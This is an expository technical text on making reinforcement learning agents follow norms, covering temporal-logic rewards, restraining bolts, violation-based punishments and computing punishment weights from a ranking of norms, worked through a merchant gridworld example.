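The objection applies to agents that learn in the real world, not to those that learn in a simulator. Felling a tree in a computer game harms nobody, but a vacuum robot in a real building would have to leave broken glass on the floor and let people step in it to learn what a planner can calculate from a weight of 40,000 and a probability of 0.125. Building a good simulator also takes knowledge of the environment, but a programmer can often write or record one without working out a table of probabilities.

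The objection also leaves out how much a learner can know from the start. The designer has stated the norms, so the agent has their automata and the punishments before it acts. If labels are attached to state-action pairs, the agent can tell that "extract at a tree" breaks the rule without trying it. A filter that removes forbidden actions during training uses the same information. The agent can't tell from this information what an action will lead to several steps later, for instance that gathering ore now will make it miss the market before dark.

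### Turning a formula into a reward

Even so, several groups have had considerable success learning temporal-logic objectives without a model. The usual approach is to convert the formula into a reward and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

With discounted rewards, the conversion can go wrong. Alur and colleagues proved that even for "eventually reach the goal", no discounted reward, however much of the history it takes into account, is right for all transition probabilities. Suppose a merchant ought to reach the market eventually, no matter when. A ferry gets it there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise sinks. The merchant can also wait for a bridge that opens with probability 0.001 at each step. Waiting is better, since the bridge is certain to open some day. But if the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the ferry is worth 0.9 and waiting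 is worth

0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

so the merchant takes the ferry. The comparison comes out right only if γ is above about 0.99989. If the bridge opens ten times less often, γ has to be above about 0.99999. A designer who doesn't know how often the bridge opens can't choose a safe value.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) presents what it describes as the first model-free solution for omega-regular objectives, a class of conditions on endless runs that includes every LTL formula. It uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead of the Rabin automata that earlier planners used. A Büchi automaton accepts runs that visit final states infinitely often. A limit-deterministic automaton leaves some moves open, but only up to a certain point, and the agent makes these moves as extra actions. For the formula "eventually,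 the floor is always clean", the agent picks the moment from which the floor has to stay clean.

Whenever the automaton reaches a final state, the run ends in a win with probability 1 − λ and otherwise continues. A run that keeps visiting final states forever is certain to win. With λ = 0.99, a run that visits them only five times has about a 5% chance of winning. An agent that maximises its chance of winning therefore tends to satisfy the formula, without having to identify an end component.

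The value of λ matters in the same way as the discount factor did. Suppose a robot must inspect the boiler again and again. A careful robot breaks down before its first inspection 10% of the time and otherwise complies forever, so it wins with probability 0.9. A hurried robot always completes 500 inspections and then stops for good, which violates the norm. With λ = 0.99, the hurried robot wins with probability 0.993, so the learner prefers it. With λ = 0.9999, that probability falls to about 0.05. Hahn and colleagues proved that every environment has a value of λ that is high enough, but, as Alur and colleagues point out, that value depends on the unknown probabilities. In practice, people choose a large default value.

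In 2021 and 2023, the same group published model-free methods for ranked lists of omega-regular objectives. These methods are the clearest evidence that lexicographic orders don't require a known model. Neufeld and colleagues object that they do not deal with normative reasoning. The designer still has to write the exceptions into the objectives. Each objective is also true or false of a whole run, so once a merchant has entered one dangerous cell, staying out of the next does not help it satisfy the objective "never in danger".

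Average rewards don't shrink with time, so they avoid the problem with the ferry. Alur and colleagues showed that these rewards can represent "eventually" and "always not" correctly, but that for "again and again" no single automaton that assigns rewards based on labels works in every environment. In 2024, Le and colleagues published a translation of LTL into average rewards that preserves the best policies, but their learner estimates the transition probabilities, so it is not model-free. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also studies average rewards.

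### Q-learning without a discount

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, dispense with the reward altogether. Their algorithm, Quasar, learns the highest probability of reaching a goal. It is ordinary Q-learning with three changes. The entries for goal states are fixed at 1, the entries for dead ends are fixed at 0, and there is no discount:

target = highest entry for s′

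Chang and Bansal proved that the table converges to the true probabilities without the designer having to choose a γ or a λ. The usual proof for Q-learning uses the discount to show that errors shrink from one step to the next. Their proof uses the expected time until the run ends instead. The result doesn't contradict the 2021 theorems, because it guarantees only that the table converges eventually, and nobody can say how many steps that will take.

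The proof requires that the agent cannot stay forever in any region that isn't final. This requirement fails if, for example, a robot can keep walking back and forth between rooms A and B. In room A, the robot can also open a hatch that leads to the goal half the time and to a pit the other half.

1. The first attempt at the hatch succeeds, and the entry for the hatch rises to 1.
2. The robot later walks from B to A. The highest entry in A is 1, so the entry for this walk also rises to 1.
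3. It walks from A to B, and this entry rises to 1 for the same reason.
4. Further attempts lower the entry for the hatch to 0.5, its correct value. The two entries for walking stay at 1, because each takes its value from the other.

The robot now prefers moving back and forth over the hatch, and more training doesn't correct this. The standard remedy is to merge each such region into a single state, in this case one state for both rooms. Chang and Bansal therefore regard their condition as a building block rather than a restriction. But merging the regions requires knowing where they are, which takes the transition graph, and a learner that starts without the graph still can't be certain of it.

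A game with a time limit meets the condition without any merging if the state includes the number of steps left. The merchant could use Quasar to learn the policy most likely to satisfy a formula, though a single formula would still not distinguish worse violations from milder ones.

Quasar also needs less memory. For a product MDP with 10,000 states and five actions, its table has 50,000 entries, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has 500 million. In one version, the agent updates its entries after each run, from the last step back to the first. The value of the goal can then spread along the whole path in a single run instead of moving back one step per run. On standard benchmark problems, this version found the optimal value every time and used far fewer samples than the best model-based learner.

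### Learned and approximate models

An agent that isn't given a model can estimate one by counting how often each action leads to each state and using the frequencies as probabilities. It can then plan with that model. Suppose the merchant tries to escape from bandits 100 times in the version of the game where a quarter of attempts succeed, and it escapes 27 times. With the Q-values used earlier, 80 after a success and 20 after a failure, it estimates the value of an attempt as 0.9 × (0.27 × 80 + 0.73 × 20) ≈ 32.6. The true value is 31.5.

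Such an estimate is good enough for most trade-offs between norms. It is unreliable when it matters whether a transition's probability is exactly zero, because the agent assigns probability zero to any transition it has never seen, and the planner may then find an end component that doesn't exist. Learning algorithms with guarantees therefore need more than the estimate. Yang and colleagues describe three examples. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) require a declared minimum for the transition probabilities. The guarantee of Fu and Topcu (2014) depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues (2019) returns a policy with a bound on its error, but the bound may be 1, which is uninformative. Chang and Bansal also list this algorithm among the methods whose guarantees depend on a quantity the learner can't observe, such as the smallest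 transition probability.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents infer norms from one another's behaviour and comply with them by planning with a model that need only be "reasonably accurate". Their simulated world has apple trees, a river that slowly gets dirty and a territory for each agent. One norm obliges agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Normally an agent plans for reward, with a penalty for each prohibition it would break. When an obligation comes into force, the agent plans how to fulfil it instead. If there are several obligations, it fulfils them in the order they arose.

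An environment model reduces the experience an agent needs if the model is supplied, but may increase it if the agent has to learn the model itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents in the apple world needed orders of magnitude less experience than model-free agents that learn norms from sanctions. Their agents had a model from the start and also learned from watching others. Quasar, which is model-free, learned faster than the model-based learner it was compared with, but that learner had to learn its model from scratch.

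An agent using this planner also ignores obligations until they come into force, so it may be at the far end of its territory when the river needs cleaning. A more thorough planner would avoid this limitation.

### How much the agent has to know

The word "model" thus covers very different amounts of knowledge:

| What somebody must supply | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Computing the best policy, and a new one when the norms change, without any trials |
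| Approximate probabilities | The same for finite or discounted tasks, with small errors |
| The transition graph | Finding end components and merging them before learning |
| A minimum for all probabilities above zero | Working out the graph from samples, with high confidence |
| An abstract model | Foreseeing in outline which norms an action will affect |
| Labels, and an environment or simulator to practise in | Q-learning on the product MDP |

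Transition probabilities still matter when the graph is known. If an action leads to the goal with a probability of one in a million and to a pit with a probability of two in a million, and otherwise changes nothing, an agent that keeps repeating it reaches the goal a third of the time. Swapping the two probabilities doubles its chance of success to two thirds, although each changes by only one in a million.

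An abstract model leaves out positions, probabilities or both. It might contain only the facts that extracting at a tree yields wood and that every route to the market crosses the bridge. An agent that must reach the market by sundown can then infer that it has to cross the bridge before sundown, but not how likely it is to arrive in time. People can often write down such facts even when nobody knows the environment's probabilities.

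Every method in the table needs the labels, even one that starts from exact probabilities.

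## Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt restricts a reinforcement learning agent without needing a model of the environment. It is named after the Star Wars device that owners attach to a droid to limit what it does. The bolt is a set of pairs (φ, r), where φ is an LTLf formula and r is a reward. The agent keeps the reward for its own task and also receives r whenever its steps so far make φ true. It learns in the product MDP with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. Because each formula has its own reward, an agent that breaks one rule can still earn the rewards for the others, which a single joint formula Φ does not allow.

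### Rules about things the agent cannot see

The agent and the bolt can use different features of the world. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can locate tables, people and trays, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It can't recognise individual guests or remember whom it has served. The bolt's formula requires that every guest get exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor get alcohol. The bolt evaluates this formula using its own source of information, such as a face-recognition service, about who the guests are, how old they are and what they have received.

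The robot never receives these facts. After each step, the bolt sends it only the current states of the automata and any reward. The robot can learn from these that bringing wine to a certain table earns no reward, without knowing that a minor sits there. In a simulation with two guests, it learned to serve both correctly after about a minute of training.

De Giacomo and colleagues used a bolt in the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. They attached the same bolt to an agent that could only move the paddle and to one that could also shoot. Both learned the required order, each with a policy suited to its abilities.

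The proof that the agent can still learn an optimal policy assumes that the bolt's hidden features would not help to predict what happens next once the agent's own features and the automaton states are known. The assumption was reasonable in the party experiment because the guests sat in fixed places. If they changed seats between parties, a robot that couldn't recognise them would not know where the minor was sitting. It couldn't work this out from the automaton states, which record only its progress through the formula.

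De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent satisfies the formulas, during training or afterwards. A designer can write a formula that the agent cannot satisfy. They also leave open how to choose the bolt's rewards. The bolt needs information about the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards so that it can scale its rewards to match.

### When idling pays

The published examples were tasks to complete, and the training program ended a game once the agent had satisfied the formula or could no longer do so. Most norms are conditional and have no such point of completion. The compliance formula "always, if β, then α" is true as long as β is false, so a restraining bolt rewards the agent at every step when the norm is not in force. Robohub gives the example of a car that must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. The car earns the reward whenever there are no pedestrians,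 so it has a reason to prolong the journey. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

Their worked example uses the small map on which a merchant that starts in the dangerous cell could earn about 68 points more by felling a tree. The bolt adds r points for every step that complies with "always, if at a tree, do not extract". The merchant has three main options:

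- Obey: it fights its way out, gathers the ore and sells it. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- Fell the tree: it gathers and sells both ore and wood, and loses the bolt's reward at the step in which it cuts. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Idle: it stays in the dangerous cell and keeps trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum and it loses 50 points. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

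For obeying to be better than felling the tree, the reward must satisfy

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

For obeying to be better than idling, it must satisfy

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

At γ = 0.9, the first condition requires r to be above 103.14 and the second requires it to be below 59.99, so no reward satisfies both. With a reward of 80, for example, obeying the norm and doing its job is worth about 596 points to the merchant, less than felling the tree (612) or idling (625).

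The calculation withholds r only for the step in which the merchant cuts the tree. Strictly, a formula that begins with "always" stays false after one violation, so the merchant would lose r at every later step too. The first bound then falls to 103.14 / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵), or about 22.01, and a reward of 40 would satisfy both conditions. But the merchant could also try to escape once, fail, and carry on as usual. This delays its income by a step and earns it r one more time. If the failed attempt doesn't otherwise reduce its total reward, the merchant gains from the delay whenever r is above 21.62. No reward is both above 22.01 and below 21.62, so the conclusion still narrowly holds.

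A lower discount factor would solve the problem on this map. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 78 makes obeying better than felling trees, idling or delaying, if a violation makes the merchant miss only one reward. Neufeld and colleagues reply that the designer may already have tuned γ to help the agent learn its task.

Another solution is to give the reward only once. De Giacomo and colleagues allow formulas to use a label, "Done", that is true only when the game is over. The merchant then gains nothing by idling, and a reward above about 194 is enough to make it spare the tree. But a single violation forfeits the whole reward, so a merchant that has to pass one dangerous cell would have no reason to avoid the next one.

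### From compliance to violation

Neufeld and colleagues solved the problem by reversing the bolt. A normative restraining bolt pairs each norm with a formula ψ that describes its violation and with a punishment weight r, which the agent loses each time it commits the violation. The idea comes from Anderson's definition of obligation by the sanction that follows disobedience. The designer can find ψ by negating the compliance formula, since "not always φ" means "eventually not φ":

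| Norm | Violation formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | eventually ( β and not α ) | Someone rides a bicycle without a helmet |
| Maintenance: from β on, keep α true until δ | eventually ( β, and ( not δ until not α ) ) | The seat-belt sign lights up, and a passenger unfastens the belt before it goes out |
| Achievement: after β, make α true before δ | eventually ( β, and ( not α until δ ) ) | Someone promises to do the shopping, and the shops close first |

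The agent now learns from the reward

R′ = R(s, a) − (total weight of the norms whose automata enter a final state at this step)

On the small map, obeying is now worth 75.4 points, idling −10.3, and felling the tree 143.0 − 0.656r. Any punishment r above 103.14 makes obeying the best of the three. The lower bound is the same as before, but there is no longer an upper bound.

Giving a reward of r for every compliant step is the same as giving r for every step and subtracting r for each step with a violation. The two designs therefore differ only by a constant r per step. If all games lasted equally long, this constant would add the same total under every policy and would not affect the merchant's choice. It does harm only because the merchant can collect more of it by making the game longer.

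Some newer methods still reward compliance. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2026 that a deep reinforcement learning method published by Xiao, Li and Wang in 2024 has the same weakness.

### Resetting the automaton after a violation

Once a violation has occurred, a formula of the form "eventually …" stays true for the rest of the game, and its automaton stays in the final state. If the agent were punished whenever the automaton is in that state, it would be punished at every later step, whatever it did. If it were punished only once, a second violation would go unpunished.

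Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton as soon as it has triggered a punishment. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, much as Kasenberg and Scheutz freeze an automaton when they suspend a norm. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues made this rule part of the product MDP. If q is the automaton's current state and q′ = δ(q, labels) is the state it would normally enter, then

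next state = q′, if q′ is not final

next state = the initial state, if q′ is final and the norm is punctual or an achievement obligation

next state = q, if q′ is final and the norm is a maintenance obligation

The seat-belt rule shows why maintenance obligations need their own reset. Suppose a passenger leaves the belt unfastened for three steps while the sign is lit. The automaton returns to "belt required" each time, and the passenger receives three punishments. If it returned to its initial state instead, it would stay there until the sign lit up again, so the passenger could remain unbelted after a single punishment.

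Returning the automaton to "pending" after a violation would be too harsh for the merchant's duty to reach the market by sundown. The sun would still be down at the next step, so the merchant would be penalized repeatedly for missing a deadline it could no longer meet. With the reset to "idle", the merchant is penalized once. The penalty is the same whether it arrives one step late or never, so a designer who cares how late it is has to add a second norm for late arrivals.

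Resetting also keeps the product MDP smaller. The automaton for a punctual obligation has only an initial and a final state, and it never stays in the final state, so it adds no states to the product. The market rule at most doubles the number of states, because only "idle" and "pending" are left.

### Permissions as cancelling rewards

A permission has no violation formula, so Neufeld and colleagues represent it by a reward that cancels a punishment. Suppose α is forbidden when β₁ is true, but permitted when β₂ is true as well. The bolt then contains two pairs:

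( eventually ( α and β₁ ), −r )

( eventually ( α and β₁ and β₂ ), +r )

An agent that does α when only β₁ is true loses r. If β₂ is also true, it loses r and gains r at the same step, so the two cancel out.

### Three tests with the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on the full merchant map, with 5,000 games of training for each set of norms.

The first set contained the "pacifist" norms, with punishments of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading during an attack. The merchant passed through the first dangerous area, unloaded there, and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources. The researchers note that without resets, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because it would have been incurring the punishment for danger anyway.

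With separate punishments, a merchant that unloads receives a punishment of 5 for its step in the dangerous area, while one that keeps its goods receives 125. Unloading doesn't cancel the punishment of 5, which fits the stricter, sub-ideal reading of contrary-to-duty obligations.

The main norm has the smaller punishment because a punishment has to outweigh what the agent gains by the violation, and that gain can be large even for a minor norm. Each item that the merchant keeps is worth 100 points at the market, so the bolt needs a large punishment to make the merchant unload. The ban on dangerous areas needs a much smaller punishment because a merchant that enters such an area also expects to lose its goods there.

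The researchers set the game so that the merchant always had to move toward the market, which left it no way around the first dangerous area. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues explained that this setting prevents the merchant from getting trapped around its home. The test therefore shows what the merchant does on the way to the market, both when it can avoid a violation and when it cannot. It does not show whether the merchant would trade at all if it could obey the ban by staying at home.

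The second test, "environmentally friendly", banned extracting wood, with a punishment of 100, but permitted it when the merchant carried none, with the permission represented by a reward of 100. The merchant cut down one tree. The third test, "early", required the merchant to visit the market before sunset, with a punishment of 50 for failing. The merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

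### Punishments set by hand

The researchers found all these punishments by trial and error. The next year they computed the smallest weights that produce the intended behaviour, which were 2.9 and 67.7 for the pacifist norms and 88.1 for the ban on wood. Their original values were therefore high enough, with some margin.

That margin does not carry over to other maps. On the small map of the worked example, the punishment for felling a tree has to exceed 103.14. With a punishment of 100, obeying is worth 75.4 points and felling the tree 77.4, so the merchant fells it. The threshold also depends on prices and the discount factor. It would rise to about 130 if wood sold for 150 points instead of 100, and to about 124 if γ were 0.95 instead of 0.9. A designer who changes the map, the prices or the discount factor has to check the punishments again.

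This is also why the 2024 design does not guarantee compliance. The best policy has the highest task reward after punishments are subtracted, so it breaks a norm if the punishment is too small. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues listed this among the weaknesses of their earlier design. They added that hand-set weights are unwieldy when norms conflict, and that the agent must be retrained whenever the norms change.

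A designer could choose enormous punishments to be safe. This is sound in theory if the agent can obey all the norms at once, because the best policy then incurs no punishments. But if norms conflict, enlarging one punishment can change which norm the agent breaks. An earlier method by Neufeld, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, treats compliance as an objective separate from the task reward, and its punishments are meant to work regardless of their size.

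Punishments also don't help much if the agent can't work out what it is being punished for. *NormGym* (2026) is a set of test environments where agents have to discover an unstated norm, with public sanctions as clues. The agents used deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network. Without punishments, one type of network completed the task in 100% of games on a familiar layout, but also kept the norm in only 6.7%. The researchers then subtracted 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision. Task completion fell to 10.7%, while the share of games in which the agent completed the task and kept the norm rose only to 8.0%. Because the researchers introduced both penalties together, the effect of each is unknown.

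An agent with a normative restraining bolt has an advantage over these agents because it can tell from the automaton states which obligations are pending, but it still has to commit violations to learn the penalties. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little avoid this by having the agent watch demonstrations before it practises. Actions that no demonstrator took are off limits from the start, so the agent commits no violations while it learns, at least if every action has a deterministic outcome and the demonstrators obey the norms. However, this also rules out harmless actions that nobody demonstrated.

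### When a permission becomes a bounty

Representing permissions as rewards has another weakness. A permission should only remove a punishment, but its reward is a separate entry in the bolt and still applies if the punishment is deleted. Suppose the ban on extracting wood is repealed and the designer deletes its punishment but forgets the permission. The merchant now earns an extra 100 points for felling a tree while carrying no wood, on top of the usual 50 for the wood. The automaton resets each time, so the merchant can earn this bonus repeatedly and may have a reason to throw away its wood before it reaches the next tree.

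The 2025 version makes this mistake easier because it lets a designer switch individual norms on and off. In the published test, the ban stayed in force throughout and the permission began after 15 steps. That order is harmless, but the design does not ensure that the permission ends when the ban does.

Even when the ban is in force, overlapping permissions can reward an act that should only be allowed. Suppose the merchant may fell a tree if it carries no wood, and also if it has a licence. A licensed merchant without wood loses 100 points for breaking the ban but gains 100 for each permission, so it ends up 100 points ahead.

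The punishment and the reward may also fail to cancel if they arrive at different steps. In the wood example, they arrive at the same step, so they cancel exactly. If the condition for the permission did not become true until five steps later, a reward of 100 would be worth 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59 points, at the time of the punishment. The merchant would still lose about 41 points for a permitted act.

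All three problems disappear if the designer writes the exception into the violation formula instead:

eventually ( at tree and extract and has wood )

With a weight of 100, this single formula gives the same punishments as the pair in the wood example, and deleting it removes both the ban and the exception. But the designer has to rewrite the formula for every new exception, which the cancelling rewards were meant to avoid.

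## Deriving punishments from a ranking of norms

Deciding which of two conflicting norms should take priority is often easier than finding the right punishments by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues therefore introduced ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer supplies a violation formula for each norm and a ranking of the norms, and an algorithm computes the punishments from these before training begins.

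An agent could also learn from the ranking directly, by comparing actions on the highest norm first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods of this kind are heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. The methods also have practical problems, such as agents that never reach the goal. A weighted sum of reward and punishments is a single number, so the Bellman equation and ordinary Q-learning apply to it. The remaining difficulty is finding weights that reproduce the ranking.

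### Designing an ethical environment

The algorithm for finding weights goes back to a group in Barcelona. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, divided the design of an agent's rewards into two steps. In the first, somebody writes down the ethical rewards. In the second, an algorithm determines how heavily these must count against the agent's own reward. The paper addresses the second step. It distinguishes a normative reward, which is negative and punishes breaking a requirement, from an evaluative reward, which is positive and goes to praiseworthy acts. With an ethical weight w, the agent learns from

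total reward = own reward + w × (normative reward + evaluative reward)

A policy is ethical if it achieves both the highest possible normative value and the highest possible evaluative value. The designer wants the ethical policy that earns the most for the agent itself. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that if an ethical policy exists, some value of w makes the desired policy the best one. Each unethical policy becomes worse than an ethical one when w is large enough, and since there are only finitely many policies to consider, the largest w needed for any of them is enough for all.

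In their test game, garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Three policies are best for some value of w:

| Policy | Own reward | Normative | Evaluative | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Hit nobody, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
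| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Solving 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27 gives the last threshold, w = 0.7. With w = 0.71, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to put the garbage in the bin on its way to the goal. A much lower weight would have stopped it from throwing garbage at the other agent.

The evaluative reward has the same weakness as a restraining bolt that rewards compliance. If the agent could take the garbage out of the bin and put it back, it could earn the reward repeatedly. The game prevents this only if the agent can bin the garbage just once.

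In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the method to several agents that learn side by side and put a shared ethical objective above their own. Another paper from that year ranks several values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues tested an agent with the values of safety, achievement (the agent's own objective) and comfort. The agent's behaviour changed with how the values were ranked.

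In the papers from 2021 to 2023, the designer writes the ethical rewards by hand. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this leaves room for human error, and they take the rewards from the norms' automata instead.

### A separate value for each norm

An ordered bolt uses the same product MDP as a normative restraining bolt, but with a list of rewards instead of one. For each norm, the agent gets −1 at every step that violates it and 0 otherwise. The task reward R is a further item on the list. The agent keeps one Q-table for each item and chooses the action with the highest value of

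Q(s, a) + r₁ Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a)

Here Q is the Q-function for the task, Q₁ is the Q-function for the first norm, and r₁ is that norm's punishment weight. Q₁(s, a) is the negative of the expected discounted number of times the agent will violate the first norm.

For example, a merchant at a tree is subject to a norm against felling it. Extracting wood has a task value of 104 and one expected violation, while walking on has a task value of 40 and no expected violations. The merchant walks on if the punishment r₁ is above 64. A single table would contain only the combined value 104 − r₁, so nobody could tell how much of it is due to the norm.

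All the tables have to describe the same future behaviour. If each table assumed the best future for its own objective, the sum could describe a future in which the merchant stays safely at home and also sells its goods at the market.

The algorithm searches for what Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritized compliance policy. This is the best policy under a lexicographic order of the norms' expected discounted violations, with the task reward last. The ranking has to cover all the norms, although they say the method could support some partial orders.

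### The convex hull

To find weights that make this policy the best, the algorithm first determines which policies can be best at all. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate the idea with guinea pigs in a maze. Each animal can reach one of four stashes of food:

| Stash | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
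| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A guinea pig's tastes are described by two weights, one for hay and one for carrot, that add up to 1. Stash 1 is best if the weight for hay is above 0.6, stash 2 if the weight for carrot is above 0.6, and stash 3 otherwise. For every combination of weights, some other stash is better than stash 4, even though none of them has at least as much of both foods.

The policies that are best for at least one set of weights form the convex hull. If one plots each policy as a point, with one axis per objective, these policies lie on the outer boundary of the cloud of points. A designer can't get an agent to follow a policy off the hull by adjusting the weights. The policy that a ranking calls for is always on the hull, because with finitely many policies, large enough weights on the higher norms reproduce the ranking.

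### Convex hull value iteration

Ordinary value iteration calculates one number for each state and action, the value of the best way to continue. Barrett and Narayanan calculate a set of value lists instead, one for each way to continue that could be best under some weights. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, updates the set for a state s and an action a as follows:

1. For each possible next state, pool the sets of all its actions and discard every list that is not best for any weights.
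2. Multiply the remaining lists by γ and by the probability of reaching that state.
3. Add the lists together in every combination, with one list from each next state, and discard again.
4. Add the immediate rewards.

Suppose an action takes the merchant to a forest or a hillside with equal probability. In the forest, it can obey a norm and earn 60 points, or violate it once and earn 100. On the hillside, the figures are 20 and 40. With γ = 0.9, each list counts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of its value:

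| In the forest | On the hillside | Expected violations | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| obey | obey | 0 | 36 |
| violate | obey | 0.45 | 54 |
| obey | violate | 0.45 | 45 |
| violate | violate | 0.9 | 63 |

The algorithm discards the third row because the second has the same number of violations and more reward. It keeps the other three rows because each is best for some punishment. If the punishment is more than 40 points per violation, the merchant should obey the norm everywhere. Between 20 and 40 points, it should violate the norm only in the forest, and below 20, it should violate it in both places.

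Barrett and Narayanan prove that the algorithm is correct by showing that, for any fixed set of weights, the best list in the set gives the same value as ordinary value iteration. But the sets can become very large because, in the worst case, every policy is best for some weights. With five actions and ten states, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies. Their own example, the game on which the merchant game is based, has two resources and two enemy cells, and only six of its policies were best for some non-negative weights.

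Neufeld and colleagues need only part of the hull, because the task always has a weight of 1 and every punishment is positive. According to Barrett and Narayanan, each such restriction on the weights on average halves the work of computing a hull.

### The linear program, by hand

Once the hull is known, the ranking identifies the target policy on it. A linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, then finds the smallest punishments that make the target the best policy:

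minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to: total value of the target ≥ total value of each other policy on the hull + ε, and every r above 0

The margin ε is a small positive number. Suppose a merchant has three policies and norm 1 ranks above norm 2:

| Policy | Violations of norm 1 | Violations of norm 2 | Task reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 − r₂ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 − r₁ |
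| C | 1 | 1 | 130 | 130 − r₁ − r₂ |

Only A keeps norm 1, so A is the target. With a margin of 1, the two conditions are

A beats B: 60 − r₂ ≥ 100 − r₁ + 1, or r₁ ≥ 41 + r₂

A beats C: 60 − r₂ ≥ 130 − r₁ − r₂ + 1, or r₁ ≥ 71

r₂ cancels out of the comparison with C because both policies break norm 2 once. The smallest solution is r₁ = 71, with r₂ just above zero. With r₂ = 0.01, A is worth 59.99, B 29 and C 58.99, so the merchant chooses A.

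If a designer raises r₂ to 50 to punish violations of norm 2 more heavily, A is worth only 10 points, C is worth 9, and B, still worth 29, becomes the best policy. The merchant then breaks the higher-ranked norm because the punishment for the lower-ranked one increased. To keep A the best policy, the designer would also have to raise r₁ to 91.

Without the margin, r₁ could be exactly 70. A and C would then be worth the same, and an agent that maximises the total could choose either. The published proof that the computed weights enforce the ranking doesn't cover such ties because it sets ε to 0, but the linear program prevents them by requiring a positive margin. A larger margin also lets the learner tell A and C apart with less accurate value estimates. With a margin of 1, the estimates have to be accurate enough to detect a difference of one point.

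When a single norm separates two policies, the condition becomes

r > extra task reward / extra expected violations

If a riskier road earns 10 points more and raises the chance of a fight from 25% to 26%, the punishment for fighting has to exceed 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. If the road raises the chance to only 25.01%, the punishment has to exceed 100,000. In an environment with many small risks, the smallest punishments that enforce a strict ranking can therefore be very large.

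### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues first consider norms that don't conflict, meaning that in every state at least one action is optimal for every norm. They prove that a single policy then minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. The condition can hold even when some violations are unavoidable, such as when a merchant has to enter a dangerous cell, provided that following one norm as well as possible never requires an action that is worse for another.

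If this condition fails, the ranking determines which norms take priority. A prioritized compliance policy always exists, and any policy optimal for the computed weights is one. As Robohub notes, the guarantee applies only if the agent learns optimal behaviour. It does not cover violations committed during learning or by an agent whose training ended too early.

Discounting can also make the policy that is optimal in the theorem's sense commit more violations than necessary. With γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as about 0.7 of a violation now, so the policy would commit those two to avoid a single one now.

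In practice, Neufeld and colleagues also shrink the linear program by comparing policies only from the states in which a game can start. This is enough for every state that the agent reaches while following its policy, but it may not be enough for other states. For example, a tree far from the merchant's usual route may not be worth the detour even without a punishment. The computed punishment may then be too small to stop the merchant from felling the tree if somebody later starts the merchant beside it.

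### The merchant's computed punishments

Neufeld and colleagues tested their method with three sets of norms:

| Norms | Smallest punishments |
|---|---|
| Visit the market before sundown (ranked first) | 15.5 |
| Stay out of dangerous areas (ranked second) | 57.5 |
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Unload if attacked in a dangerous area | 67.7 |
| Do not extract wood | 88.1 |
| Permission to extract while carrying no wood, from step 15 on | −88.1 |

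In the first test, the two norms conflict because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. A merchant given only the ban on dangerous areas circled near its home until the game ended. A merchant given both norms and the computed punishments passed through the unavoidable dangerous area, avoided a second one even though the route through it offered more resources, and reached the market before sundown. The merchant trained for 10,000 games in this test and 5,000 in the others.

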